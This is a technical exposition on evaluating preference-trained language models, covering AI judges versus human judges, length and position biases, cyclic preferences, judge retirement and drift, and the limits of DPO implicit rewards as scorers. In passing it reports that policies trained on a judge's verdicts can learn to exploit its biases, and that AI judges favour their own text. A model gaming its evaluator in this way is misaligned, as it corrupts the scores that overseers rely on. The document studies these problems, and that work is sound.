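Rafailov and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could stand in for human judges. They compared summaries from each of three policies of different quality with summaries from PPO at temperature 0, its best setting, and had human volunteers and GPT-4 judge the same matchups. GPT-4 judged them under two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the important points, and the concise prompt added that a good summary leaves out unimportant details. The researchers wrote the concise prompt after noticing that, under the simple one, GPT-4 favored longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

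| Compared with PPO at temperature 0 | DPO, temperature 0.25 | Supervised fine-tuning, temperature 0.25 | PPO, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgments | 272 | 122 | 199 |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| Win rate, GPT-4 with concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Win rate, human judges | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4 agrees with a human, simple prompt | 70% | 77% | 86% |
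| GPT-4 agrees with a human, concise prompt | 67% | 79% | 85% |
| Two humans agree | 65% | not measured | 87% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, and the policies ranked in the same order under all three sets of win rates. This is decent evidence for using GPT-4 as the judge, as the researchers concluded.

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 judged that DPO lost to PPO, 47% to 53%. Adding one sentence about concision to the prompt made DPO the winner. Human judges preferred DPO 58% of the time, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 64% from 272 judgments, so the simple prompt picked the wrong winner and would have made the paper's main comparison look quite different. Yet the simple prompt agreed with individual human verdicts slightly more often than the concise prompt did, 70% against 67%. A judge can agree with humans on more pairs and still estimate the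 win rate less accurately, because a steady preference for long summaries doesn't average out as random mistakes do. Even the concise prompt put the supervised policy's win rate at 32%, 11 points below the human figure.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), an AI judge of persuasive arguments matched the majority vote of human judges 72% of the time, while two individual people agreed with each other only 56% of the time. This gap slightly overstates the judge's advantage, because it is easier to agree with a majority than with one person.

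### Position, length and house style

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tests eight AI judges on four sets of answers with known correct or human verdicts. On LLMBar, a set built to fool judges, the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, changed its verdict 32% of the time when the two answers were swapped. The best of the newer judges still did so about 12% of the time, and the newest, MiniMax-M2.7, 14.7% of the time. Better judges were also less biased toward padded answers, with the measure of that bias falling from 0.547 to about 0.13. No judge was best on all four sets.

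Order effects are easy to average out, and length effects are usually handled with a statistical correction. Lambert notes that two benchmarks with AI judges, AlpacaEval and WildBench, both added one after developers learned to raise scores with chattier models. The method fits a regression with the difference in length as one input, then estimates the win rate at equal lengths. When Xu and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with human votes on Chatbot Arena, the correction raised the rank correlation from 81.4% to 95.0%. Replacing the single baseline with a full tournament, without correcting for length, raised it only to 85.4%.

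Correcting for length can also go too far, because people often like longer answers. Lambert describes Starling Beta, a 2024 chat model whose answers grew longer during training and which rose ten places in Arena's human voting. A correction that treats all extra length as padding would remove some of that gain.

AI judges also recognize and favor their own text, according to research reviewed in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), and later work links this to how familiar the text is to the judge. A judge might therefore reward a policy for having learned from the judge's own model family. A panel of judges from different developers can help, but only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. Yang and colleagues model this with a correlation ρ between the judges' errors. If five judges are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time when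 their errors are independent, but only 71% of the time when ρ = 0.7. For five samples of a single judge, the researchers measured ρ between 0.66 and 0.97, depending on the model. Mixing judges from different families also fell short of what independent errors would give.

Weighting the judges helps a little. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates each judge's reliability as part of the Bradley–Terry fit, but this can't detect a bias that all the judges share. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising inside chatbot answers, a majority vote of eight AI judges did worse at predicting human preferences than a single 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences. For some purposes, adding human data helps more than adding judges.

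### Preferences that go in circles

A judge's preferences can be cyclic, which no reward function can represent. *ELSPR* (2025) describes how this can happen when answers have different strengths. Suppose three answers differ in rigor, vividness and richness of detail, and the judge compares them in pairs, picking whichever is better on two of those qualities. The judge can then prefer the first answer to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

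| | Rigor | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | best | middle | worst |
| Answer B | worst | best | middle |
| Answer C | middle | worst | best |

Suppose judges prefer answer B to A, C to B and A to C, each 70% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, and a reward model trained on them would do the same. Instead of using a reward model, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proposes finding a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no rival can beat more than half the time.

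This is an argument for direct comparison, because a table of head-to-head results can show a cycle, unlike a column of scores. But a cycle also leaves the developer with no best policy to release. Rafailov and colleagues mention a concept theorists use in this case, the von Neumann winner, which is a policy that wins at least half its matches against any other. In the example, a policy that gives each of the three answers a third of the time qualifies, although few developers would want to release it.

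Cycles seem to be common for single prompts and rare for whole policies. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo judge triplets of language models on several hundred prompts and found cycles on 4% to 8% of them, most often when the three models were close in quality. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge, the rate was 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected from a judge choosing at random. When they averaged over all prompts and both answer orders, they found no cycles among the 20 models. Weaker departures from transitivity remained, like the one involving Claude 3 Opus, and were enough to reorder the rankings when the baseline changed.

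### When the judge changes

Win rates are comparable over time only if the judge stays the same, and companies eventually retire commercial judges. Rafailov and colleagues used gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI shut down on March 26, 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page. Nobody can now recompute the paper's win rates with the same judge. OpenAI will retire the original GPT-5 and o3 on December 11, 2026, and the last GPT-4o versions on January 14, 2027. GPT-4o was the main judge for the 16 Olmo 3 checkpoints in the study of instrumental convergence.

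A model can also change or become unavailable while its name stays the same. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, checked for this by having every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. Partway through, one provider withdrew its judge, which then refused all 12 essays.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave the same machine-learning research proposals to old and new versions of three open-weight judges, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download. The new Qwen judge was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, which recalibration could mostly correct. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals a single score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific critique of each proposal, and its counts of defects still separated good proposals from flawed ones, so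 reading its comments would not have revealed the problem. Recalibration can't undo a change like that, because no formula that takes only the old score can predict different new scores for two proposals that had the same old one.

A team can avoid losing its judge to retirement by using an open-weight model and keeping one exact version of the parameters, prompt and sampling settings. Even so, the judge's scores can stop matching human opinion as the material changes. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift and attributes it to new kinds of users, new policies about what counts as acceptable, and new kinds of cases. To detect changes in the judge itself, *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes regularly rescoring a fixed set of examples with human labels. Because the examples and labels stay the same, any change in the result must come from the judge. Fixed examples won't show whether a pinned judge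 still agrees with people on new material, so the team needs fresh human labels for that.

A pinned AI judge is also a fixed learned evaluator, and Lambert's textbook covers such judges as a form of generative reward modeling. Like a reward model, it can score one answer at a time, and its accuracy can be similar. Chi and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on 20,160 earlier Arena votes, and it matched later votes about 70% of the time, against 69.1% for their best AI judge. The pinned judge still has some advantages. A developer can change its criteria by editing a prompt, and its pairwise verdicts can reveal a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But a policy trained on its verdicts, as in Raychev and colleagues' experiments, can learn to exploit its biases. A team that wants a check independent of any frozen model has to ask people, and in the DPO study two people agreed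 on only 65% of the closest comparisons.

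## The case for reading the objective off the policy itself

A fixed reward model and a judge are both separate from the policy, and a team has to build, buy or recruit them. A developer who has just trained a policy with DPO might call that duplicated work, because the policy has already learned from people's preferences and its implicit reward, β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], is a formula for recovering those preferences. Lambert thinks people often miss that DPO, though it looks like a way of training a policy directly, is at its core learning a reward model whose parameters are the policy's own.

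### Theorem 1 of the DPO paper

Preference data can't determine the constant that a reward function adds for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent functions predict the same preferences. They also have the same optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective, because adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) in the formula for that policy by exp(f(x)/β). Neither the preference data nor the optimal policy can therefore identify a reward function beyond its equivalence class.

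Under mild assumptions, every class of reward functions consistent with Bradley–Terry preferences contains a function of the form β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], whatever the reference policy (Theorem 1). The proof starts with any reward function r and its optimal policy π_r. Subtracting β log Z(x) from r gives a function in the same class, because Z(x) depends only on the prompt. By the formula for r in the DPO derivation, this function equals β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

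The formula picks out one member of each class, the one whose partition function equals 1 on every prompt:

sum over y of π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) = 1

In the earlier example of the two summaries, with rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, this member has rewards of 0.705 and −0.295. The reference policy wrote the first summary 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time, and 0.2 × e^0.705 + 0.8 × e^(−0.295) comes to 1. If the original rewards had been 101 and 100, Z(x) would have been e^100 times larger, and subtracting its logarithm would have given 0.705 and −0.295 again.

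The implicit reward has a natural zero, while a reward model's zero is set by convention. A response scores 0 if the policy and the reference are equally likely to write it, and above 0 if the policy is more likely to than the reference. Rafailov and colleagues count this as a practical advantage. Reinforcement learning is unstable when rewards have an arbitrary offset, so developers normally subtract a baseline, which the implicit reward doesn't need.

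The theorem shows that for every reward function there is some policy that encodes it, so in principle a developer loses no information by storing the reward that way. The theorem doesn't cover whether a particular training run arrives at the policy that encodes people's actual preferences, which is an empirical question.

An explicit reward model learns from a fixed set of texts, and the policy then drifts away from them. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that the implicit reward avoids this problem because it stays aligned with the policy throughout training and needs no training phase of its own. That is true almost by definition, but a score that always moves with the policy may not reveal when the policy goes wrong.

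### The same idea for a sequence of decisions

A chatbot's reply is one action, but a robot takes hundreds, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, worked out a version for this case at about the same time as the DPO paper. It rests on an equation that holds for any policy:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[ V(s′) ]

Here s is the current state, a the action and r(s, a) the immediate reward. The next state is s′, and E is an average over the possible next states, since the environment may be partly random. V(s′) is the value of that state, meaning the total reward the policy can expect from there on. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Q(s, a) is then the total expected reward from taking action a now and following the policy afterwards. Rearranging gives

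r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]

Suppose γ = 0.9 and a robot earns 10 for picking up a cup. The state next to the cup is worth 10, so the step into that state has a Q of 9. The implied reward for that step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which is correct because the robot earns nothing until it picks up the cup.

For a fixed policy, each Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so a developer who has one can compute the other. Hejna and Sadigh credit earlier work by Garg and colleagues, who used this relationship to learn from expert demonstrations. Their method is called inverse soft-Q learning, where "soft" refers to an entropy term in the objective that is closely related to the KL penalty.

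When a reinforcement learning algorithm fits a Q-function to a separate reward network, any error in the network passes into the Q-function and then into the policy. Hejna and Sadigh replace r in the Bradley–Terry formula with Q − γE[V], summed over the steps of each clip. They then adjust the Q-function directly until its implied rewards predict which clip people chose, alternating with updates to V that push it toward the value of the best policy. This removes the inner loop of reinforcement learning, because there is no finished reward function to optimize separately.

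The last step gives the policy, π(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/α ), where μ is the policy that produced the data and α corresponds to β. Taking logarithms gives α log[ π(a|s) / μ(a|s) ] = Q(s, a) − V(s). If the episode ends after one action, Q is r and V is α log Z, so both sides equal DPO's implicit reward. Hejna and Sadigh note that their method reduces to DPO's in that case.

The free constant causes more trouble here than in DPO. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged but raises Q, so training can push Q up without limit. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on large implied rewards to stop this. Without the penalty, the score on one simulated hopping task fell from 73.6 to 10.4.

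The paper compares its method with the same learning algorithm plus a separate reward network on eight simulated locomotion and robot-arm tasks, using real human preferences. By the paper's count, the new method did as well or better on six, treating near-ties as equal, though on one it scored 74.5 against 103.0. It used about 279,000 parameters, compared with 348,000, and its results varied less from run to run.

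Hejna and Sadigh got all of those scores by running each policy in the simulator and measuring its normalized performance on the environment's true reward, which the method had not used in training. They didn't use the implied rewards for any comparison. They also say a core limitation is that the implied reward and the policy both change during training, and that learning is sometimes less stable than with a fixed reward function.

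### Implicit rewards as scorers

If a policy contains a reward model, it should be able to score responses as a reward model does. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 models on prompts that each came with a good response and a worse one. A model gets an item right if it scores the good response higher. For a DPO policy, the score was the log ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, so the test covered only DPO policies whose reference model was available.

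| Model | Overall | Chat | Reasoning | Older preference test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B, explicit reward model | 89.0 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| Tülu 2, 70B, trained with DPO | 76.1 | 97.5 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Tülu 2, 7B, trained with DPO | 71.7 | 97.5 | 71.8 | 47.7 |

Random guessing scores 50. The implicit rewards matched the best explicit model on ordinary chat and comfortably beat chance on reasoning, which is decent for models not trained to score. On the older sets of human preferences, they scored close to chance. The models also differ in base model and training data, so the table can't isolate the effect of the method. Implicit rewards had dropped out of the top ranks by the benchmark's successor, *RewardBench 2*, where the 21 leading models listed by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) are all explicit reward models or AI judges.

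Another use is to let the policy label its own training data. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) notes that a finished DPO run also provides a reward model, without separate reward training. The procedure described in *Dr. SoW* (2024) computes the log ratio between the models after and before DPO for each of two new responses, then labels the response with the higher ratio as preferred. Those labels are used for another round of DPO.

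Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared self-labelling with labels from an explicit reward model trained on the same preferences. They measured a small Gemma model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The first round of DPO raised the win rate from 5.9% to 10.1%. From there, two more rounds of self-labelling raised it to 11.1%, while two rounds with the explicit reward model raised it to 13.9%, a gain almost four times as large.

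### Rewards for single steps

Unlike an ordinary reward model, the implicit reward can score each step of a response. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time, so the log ratio also splits into one score per token. Adding up the token scores in a step of reasoning gives a score for that step, which researchers call a process reward. Normally they need labels on every step to train a model that gives process rewards.

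Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, proved what these partial sums mean. Take an unfinished response and imagine the reference policy completing it in every possible way. The sum of token scores so far equals

β log( average over completions of exp( r(y)/β ) )

where r(y) is the implicit reward of the finished response. This works because the average of π/π_ref over the reference's own completions is 1, so only the ratio for the part already written survives. The result lies between the plain average of the final rewards and the best one, closer to the best when β is small.

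One study trained scorers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, labeled only by whether the final answer was right. Three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct itself, then wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and a scorer picked one. The three models averaged 39.1% correct without a scorer and 50.4% with the DPO scorer, which was trained on pairs of solutions. Another implicit scorer, trained on single solutions marked right or wrong, averaged 48.4%. Math-Shepherd, which labels each step by sampling several completions from it, reached 47.8% on the same training problems. It needed 38.8 times as much computation for data and training as the single-solution scorer, and an even larger multiple of what the DPO scorer needed.

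PRIME does this during reinforcement learning. An implicit reward model gives a reward to every token in each batch of new responses, using only labels for the final answers (*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, 2024). PRIME uses these rewards directly to estimate how much each token helped (*Beyond Pipelines*, 2025). The benefit looks uneven. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared PRIME with a standard algorithm that used only whether the answer was right. PRIME scored higher on two Qwen models (15.2% vs. 14.5% and 34.4% vs. 33.5%) and lower on two Llama models.

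Gao, Chen and colleagues think the step scores are often wrong because training constrains only their total. If the scores in a correct solution must total 4, its two steps could score 2 and 2 or 9 and −5 with the same loss. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the faulty step in a solution, a small DPO scorer got an F1 score of 27.8 out of 100. Training the same kind of log ratio to predict eventual success from every partial solution raised the score to 39.1. With an 8-billion-parameter model the gap was much smaller, 42.4 for DPO against 45.6.

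The boldest version of the argument doesn't require training a scorer at all. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores the steps of AI agents using the log ratio between a model its developer has already trained by reinforcement learning and the public base model it came from. The paper proves that for an optimal policy, β log(π/π_ref) equals an action's advantage, Q − V, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. This holds even when the environment responds unpredictably. The reward itself can't be recovered in that setting, because that requires V for the current and next states, which the two models' action probabilities don't provide.

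On four agent benchmarks, with attempts from two models, the log ratio was better than dedicated reward models at picking a successful attempt out of eight. It also predicted failure better than a strong commercial AI judge. Oh and colleagues chose the way of combining token scores that worked best for each task, which probably inflates the results a little. The reference model also can't be too close to the trained one or too far from it, or the ratio mostly measures something else.

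### What it costs

This approach saves work in training, but scoring offsets some of the savings. Each response needs a likelihood pass through both the policy and the reference model, so the developer has to keep the reference model for as long as the scores are in use. Lambert points out that DPO training can avoid holding both models in memory by computing the reference's probabilities in advance. That works for a fixed dataset, but new responses need a new pass through the reference model.

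Yuan and colleagues found that writing and scoring solutions took about 50% longer with the implicit scorer than with an ordinary one when a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and 10% longer when a 70-billion-parameter model did. Dropping the reference model at scoring time caused little or no loss of accuracy, at least when the scorer started from a model that had already been through preference training.

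The researchers then had the scorers solve the math problems themselves. The original Llama model got 45.2% right. After DPO it was the best scorer but got only 25.8% right. The only version that improved as a solver was the worst scorer. A model can evidently rank other models' solutions well but write poor ones itself, which the researchers found by checking its answers against the correct ones.

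Theorem 1 applies to this model as much as to any other DPO model, so the claim that a policy containing its reward needs no separate evaluator has to hold for it too. A defender of the implicit reward could fairly reply that the model was built to score and that nobody planned to release it as a policy, but the claim covers any policy that contains its reward.

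## Whether rewards implied by different policies can be compared

The average implicit reward of a DPO policy on its own responses measures only how far the policy has moved from its reference. A team with two DPO policies and no reward model could compute this average for each and release the policy with the higher one, without an outside judge or further training. But a policy that moved in the wrong direction can easily get the higher score.

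### What a policy scores under its own reward

Call this average the policy's self-score. For one prompt x,

self-score of π = average over y sampled from π of β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The last step is the definition of KL divergence and doesn't depend on what people think of the responses. KL divergence is never negative, so every policy gets a self-score of at least 0, and only a policy identical to its reference gets exactly 0.

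The team might hope to correct for distance by using the full training objective, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the average reward. But then

β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = 0

for every policy. A well-trained policy gets 0, and so does a policy that someone trained on the same data with all the labels reversed. The reference policy gets 0 too, because its own implicit reward is 0 for every response, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) points out.

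*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives the general formula, which also covers a rival policy q. Under π's implicit reward, the objective for q is the average over q's responses of β log(π/π_ref) − β log(q/π_ref). The π_ref terms cancel, leaving the average of β log(π/q), which is −β · KL( q ‖ π ). This is 0 for π and negative for every other policy. Each policy scores higher than all others under its own implicit reward, because that reward is defined as the one for which that policy is optimal.

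### Three answers and two policies

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −1. Two developers start from the same reference policy, use β = 1, and end up with policies A and B.

| | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reference policy's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Policy A's probability | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
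| Policy B's probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| A's implicit reward | 0.182 | 0 | −0.693 |
| B's implicit reward | −0.916 | 0 | 0.916 |

A's self-score is 0.6 × 0.182 − 0.1 × 0.693 = 0.040, and B's is −0.2 × 0.916 + 0.5 × 0.916 = 0.275. A team that picks the policy with the higher self-score would release B, which gives the bad answer half the time.

Scoring each policy with the other's reward doesn't help:

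| | A's answers | B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Scored with A's implicit reward | 0.040 | −0.310 |
| Scored with B's implicit reward | −0.458 | 0.275 |
| Scored with the true reward | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Each policy beats its rival under its own reward, and only the last row can break the tie.

The choice of β can also flip the ranking. If B's developer had used β = 0.1, B could give the same answers with the same probabilities, but its implicit rewards would be a tenth as large and its self-score would be 0.027, below A's 0.040. The team would then correctly release A, but for a reason unrelated to the answers. Developers do try very different values of β. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024) tried seven values between 0.01 and 100, a range over which the self-score of an unchanged policy varies by a factor of 10,000. Dividing by β removes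 the problem but leaves the plain KL divergence, which doesn't measure quality.

Self-scores are no better for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose A and B are an early and a late checkpoint from one training run that started at the reference. The self-score rises from 0 at the reference to 0.040 at A and 0.275 at B, while the true score rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and then falls to −0.3.

Developers more often chart the average implicit reward of a fixed set of responses from the preference data, and that average usually falls. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) explain why in *From r to Q*. Over responses sampled from the reference policy, the average implicit reward is −β · KL( π_ref ‖ π ), so it starts at 0 and becomes negative once the policy changes. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. When they did supervised fine-tuning before DPO, the implicit rewards of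 both the preferred and the rejected summaries fell, while the gap between them grew. Without that fine-tuning, the rewards of the preferred summaries stayed above 0 and showed little trend. In the example, B's implicit reward averages 0.275 over B's own answers and −0.275 over the reference's answers, so the sign of the average doesn't show whether B is a good policy, and neither does the direction of the curve.

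### References, constants and moving rewards

Even if both developers use the same β, they may have started from different reference policies. The reference is typically the developer's own model after supervised fine-tuning, according to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), so two companies will almost never share one. If A's developer had started from a reference that answers as B does, the same policy A would have a self-score of 0.6 × log 3 + 0.1 × log 0.2 ≈ 0.498 instead of 0.040, and the implicit reward of the good answer would rise from 0.182 to 1.099. Some methods also update the reference during training, which changes the reward function partway through a run.

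The constant that DPO drops for each prompt, β log Z(x), does more damage than it first appears to. For training it is harmless, since it cancels when the two responses answer the same prompt. For comparing policies, it contains much of what the team wanted to know. With the true rewards and β = 1,

Z = 0.5 × e + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × e^(−1) ≈ 1.733, so log Z ≈ 0.550

The optimal policy gives the good answer about 78% of the time, the mediocre one 17% and the bad one 4%. Its objective, the average true reward minus the KL penalty, is 0.550, which is exactly log Z. The objective is 0.460 for A, 0.3 for the reference and −0.575 for B, which is a sensible ranking. But the optimal policy's implicit rewards are the true rewards minus 0.550, so its objective under them is 0. The dropped constant is the highest objective value any policy can reach, so dropping it removes the information about how well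 the optimal policy did.

The constant also separates easy prompts from hopeless ones. If all possible answers to one prompt are equally excellent and all possible answers to another are equally dangerous, the optimal policy matches the reference on both, and the implicit reward is 0 for every answer. The team can't recover the constant from the policy, because the formula for Z needs the original reward, and using the implicit reward instead always gives Z = 1. *GIFT* (2025) notes a related limitation of DPO training, which can learn only from pairs of responses and not from a rating of a single response.

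Because the implicit reward depends on the policy, each checkpoint of a DPO run has a different reward function. A change in score between checkpoints may therefore come from the responses, the reward function, or both.

Two developers with the same data, reference and β can still end up with different implicit rewards. The theorem that every reward function has a policy that encodes it, up to a constant per prompt, assumes that the policy is unrestricted. A real network has a limited number of parameters, so it can express only some policies and therefore only some implicit rewards, which is why *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator* calls DPO misspecified. A small model and a large one may fit the same people's preferences with quite different reward functions.

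### Sequences of decisions

Hejna and Sadigh's version for robots computes the reward of a step as r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ V(s′) ]. This adds two more ways for the implied reward to change without any change in the policy, one of which is the choice of γ. In the earlier robot example, a step toward the cup had a Q of 9 and led to a state worth 10. The implied reward for that step is 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 with γ = 0.9, but 9 − 0.5 × 10 = 4 if an analyst uses γ = 0.5 with the same Q-function.

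The implied reward also depends on the environment's dynamics. Suppose the floor is slippery, so the step succeeds only half the time and otherwise leaves the robot in its old state, which is worth 9. The expected next value is then 9.5, and the same Q of 9 implies a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 9.5 = 0.45. Two laboratories that test robots on different floors therefore can't compare implied rewards, even if everything else is the same.

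Language models that answer a prompt in one go avoid both problems. The next state is always the old text plus one token, and developers typically don't use a discount factor. In this setting, the 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues derives, for each token,

β log[ π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The log ratio for a token is the reward plus the change in value from one partial text to the next. Summing over the tokens of a whole response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the value of the prompt, which corresponds to β log Z(x). Comparing two policies' scores for single tokens is therefore less reliable than comparing their scores for whole responses, because token scores have an unknown constant for every partial text and whole-response scores have only one per prompt. Two policies that are optimal for the same reward under different values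 of β can have different scores for the same token.

When a model uses tools, its environment can be random, since a web search or a program can return different results on different tries. Computing the values then requires averaging over these results, and the policy's own probabilities don't describe how likely each one is.

### Freezing one pair

A defender of implicit rewards can answer most of these objections by freezing one trained policy, along with its reference and β, and using them to score every other policy's responses. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the implicit reward of a trained DPO model this way, as a standalone reward function that developers can use.

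Scoring every policy with the same frozen policy and reference does fix the scale. The scores share one reference, one β and one constant per prompt, which cancels when the team compares two policies on the same prompts. Training other policies doesn't change the scorer. But the frozen pair is a fixed reward model made of two language models, and it can be wrong like any other reward model. If the team freezes A, then A scores 0.040, the reference −0.047 and B −0.310, which is the true order. If the team freezes B, then B scores 0.275, the reference −0.275 and A −0.458, which is the reverse of the true order.

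The frozen policy shouldn't be one of the candidates, though. With the KL penalty included, every other candidate's objective is −β · KL( q ‖ π ), so the comparison ranks policies by how closely they resemble the frozen one, which always wins. Without the penalty it can lose, but only because the reward favors exaggeration. A policy that always gives the good answer scores 0.182 under A's reward, while A itself scores 0.040. Here the exaggeration is an improvement, but under B's reward a policy that always gives the bad answer scores highest.

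In theory, an explicit reward model has the same property, because each reward has one optimal policy and the KL-penalized objective measures distance from it. But usually nobody has trained that policy, so no candidate is guaranteed to win.

### How accurate a frozen implicit reward is

If the frozen pair is a reward model, the team should check whether it is better than a scorer trained in the ordinary way on the same data. Lin and colleagues (2024) made this comparison using three language models of 2 and 7 billion parameters. They trained explicit and implicit reward models on one of three preference datasets, then measured how often each scored the preferred response higher on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

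On the familiar data, explicit and implicit reward models were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of the experiments. On the unfamiliar data, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of them, and the implicit models' accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most. For example, for the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the implicit version was more accurate on familiar data (81.2% to 79.1%) but less accurate on unfamiliar data (64.3% to 65.3%).

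The explicit models averaged only about 66% on unfamiliar data, where guessing gets 50%, so the three-point gap is roughly a sixth of their lead over guessing. In iterative DPO, which runs DPO in repeated rounds, win rate rose more when the explicit model labeled the data than when the policy itself did. The researchers attribute this to the explicit model's greater robustness.

The researchers also tested the models on familiar prompts with responses from a different model, which is similar to using one reward model to score several policies. They took prompts from one of the training datasets, generated new answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model before and after iterative DPO, and had GPT-4 label the pairs. The explicit model was again more accurate.

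There are exceptions. Among 2-billion-parameter models trained on the Arena votes, the implicit model scored higher on RewardBench, 60.1% to 56.3%. With the other two training sets, it trailed by 6 or 7 points.

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and looked for the cause. They separated two kinds of unfamiliar data: responses with similar meaning but different wording, and responses on a different subject.

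| Training data | Test data | Explicit model's accuracy | Implicit model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Math | Held-out math | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Math | Math from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit models handled new wording much worse but, when trained on chat, did about 10 points better on new subjects. On ordinary held-out chat they did 10 points worse, whereas Lin and colleagues had found rough equality. The two studies used different models and settings, so it's hard to say which result is more typical. Razin and colleagues attribute the gap they found to held-out chat having much the same meaning as the training data in different words.

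The proposed cause is the way each model computes its score. An explicit reward model applies a small layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, and two paraphrases tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward depends on the probability of the exact tokens. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so making an answer more likely to start with "I agree" takes probability away from other openings, such as "Absolutely". Training can thus lower the reward of a response that means the same thing as the preferred one.

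In a small experiment, researchers wrote four responses that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to score agreement higher. Both kinds of model got every pair right with the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models still got every pair right, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, far worse than guessing.

Weakness on new wording is more worrying when comparing policies, because the policies answer the same prompts and their responses mostly differ in phrasing, style and emphasis. A frozen implicit reward may therefore favor whichever policy writes most like the preference data it was trained on. The implicit scorer may be the better choice if the prompts are from a new subject, though 72% is weak evidence for choosing between two checkpoints that are close in quality.

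Newer models haven't clearly closed the gap between implicit and explicit rewards. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO. This implicit reward picked the right response in 55.4% of pairs, while explicit reward models of 7 and 8 billion parameters got between 61.9% and 70.0%. The models also differ in training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using an implicit reward.

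Razin and colleagues found that an implicit reward model can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. This contradicts a popular explanation for the gap, that implicit models have the harder job because they must learn to do both. They trained models to tell whether a list of points in a network was a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit models were right 99.3% of the time and the explicit models 98.0%, yet the implicit models didn't write a single correct route. To recognize correct answers, a policy only has to make them more likely than they were under the reference by a fixed factor, so answers that were very unlikely under the reference can remain very unlikely.

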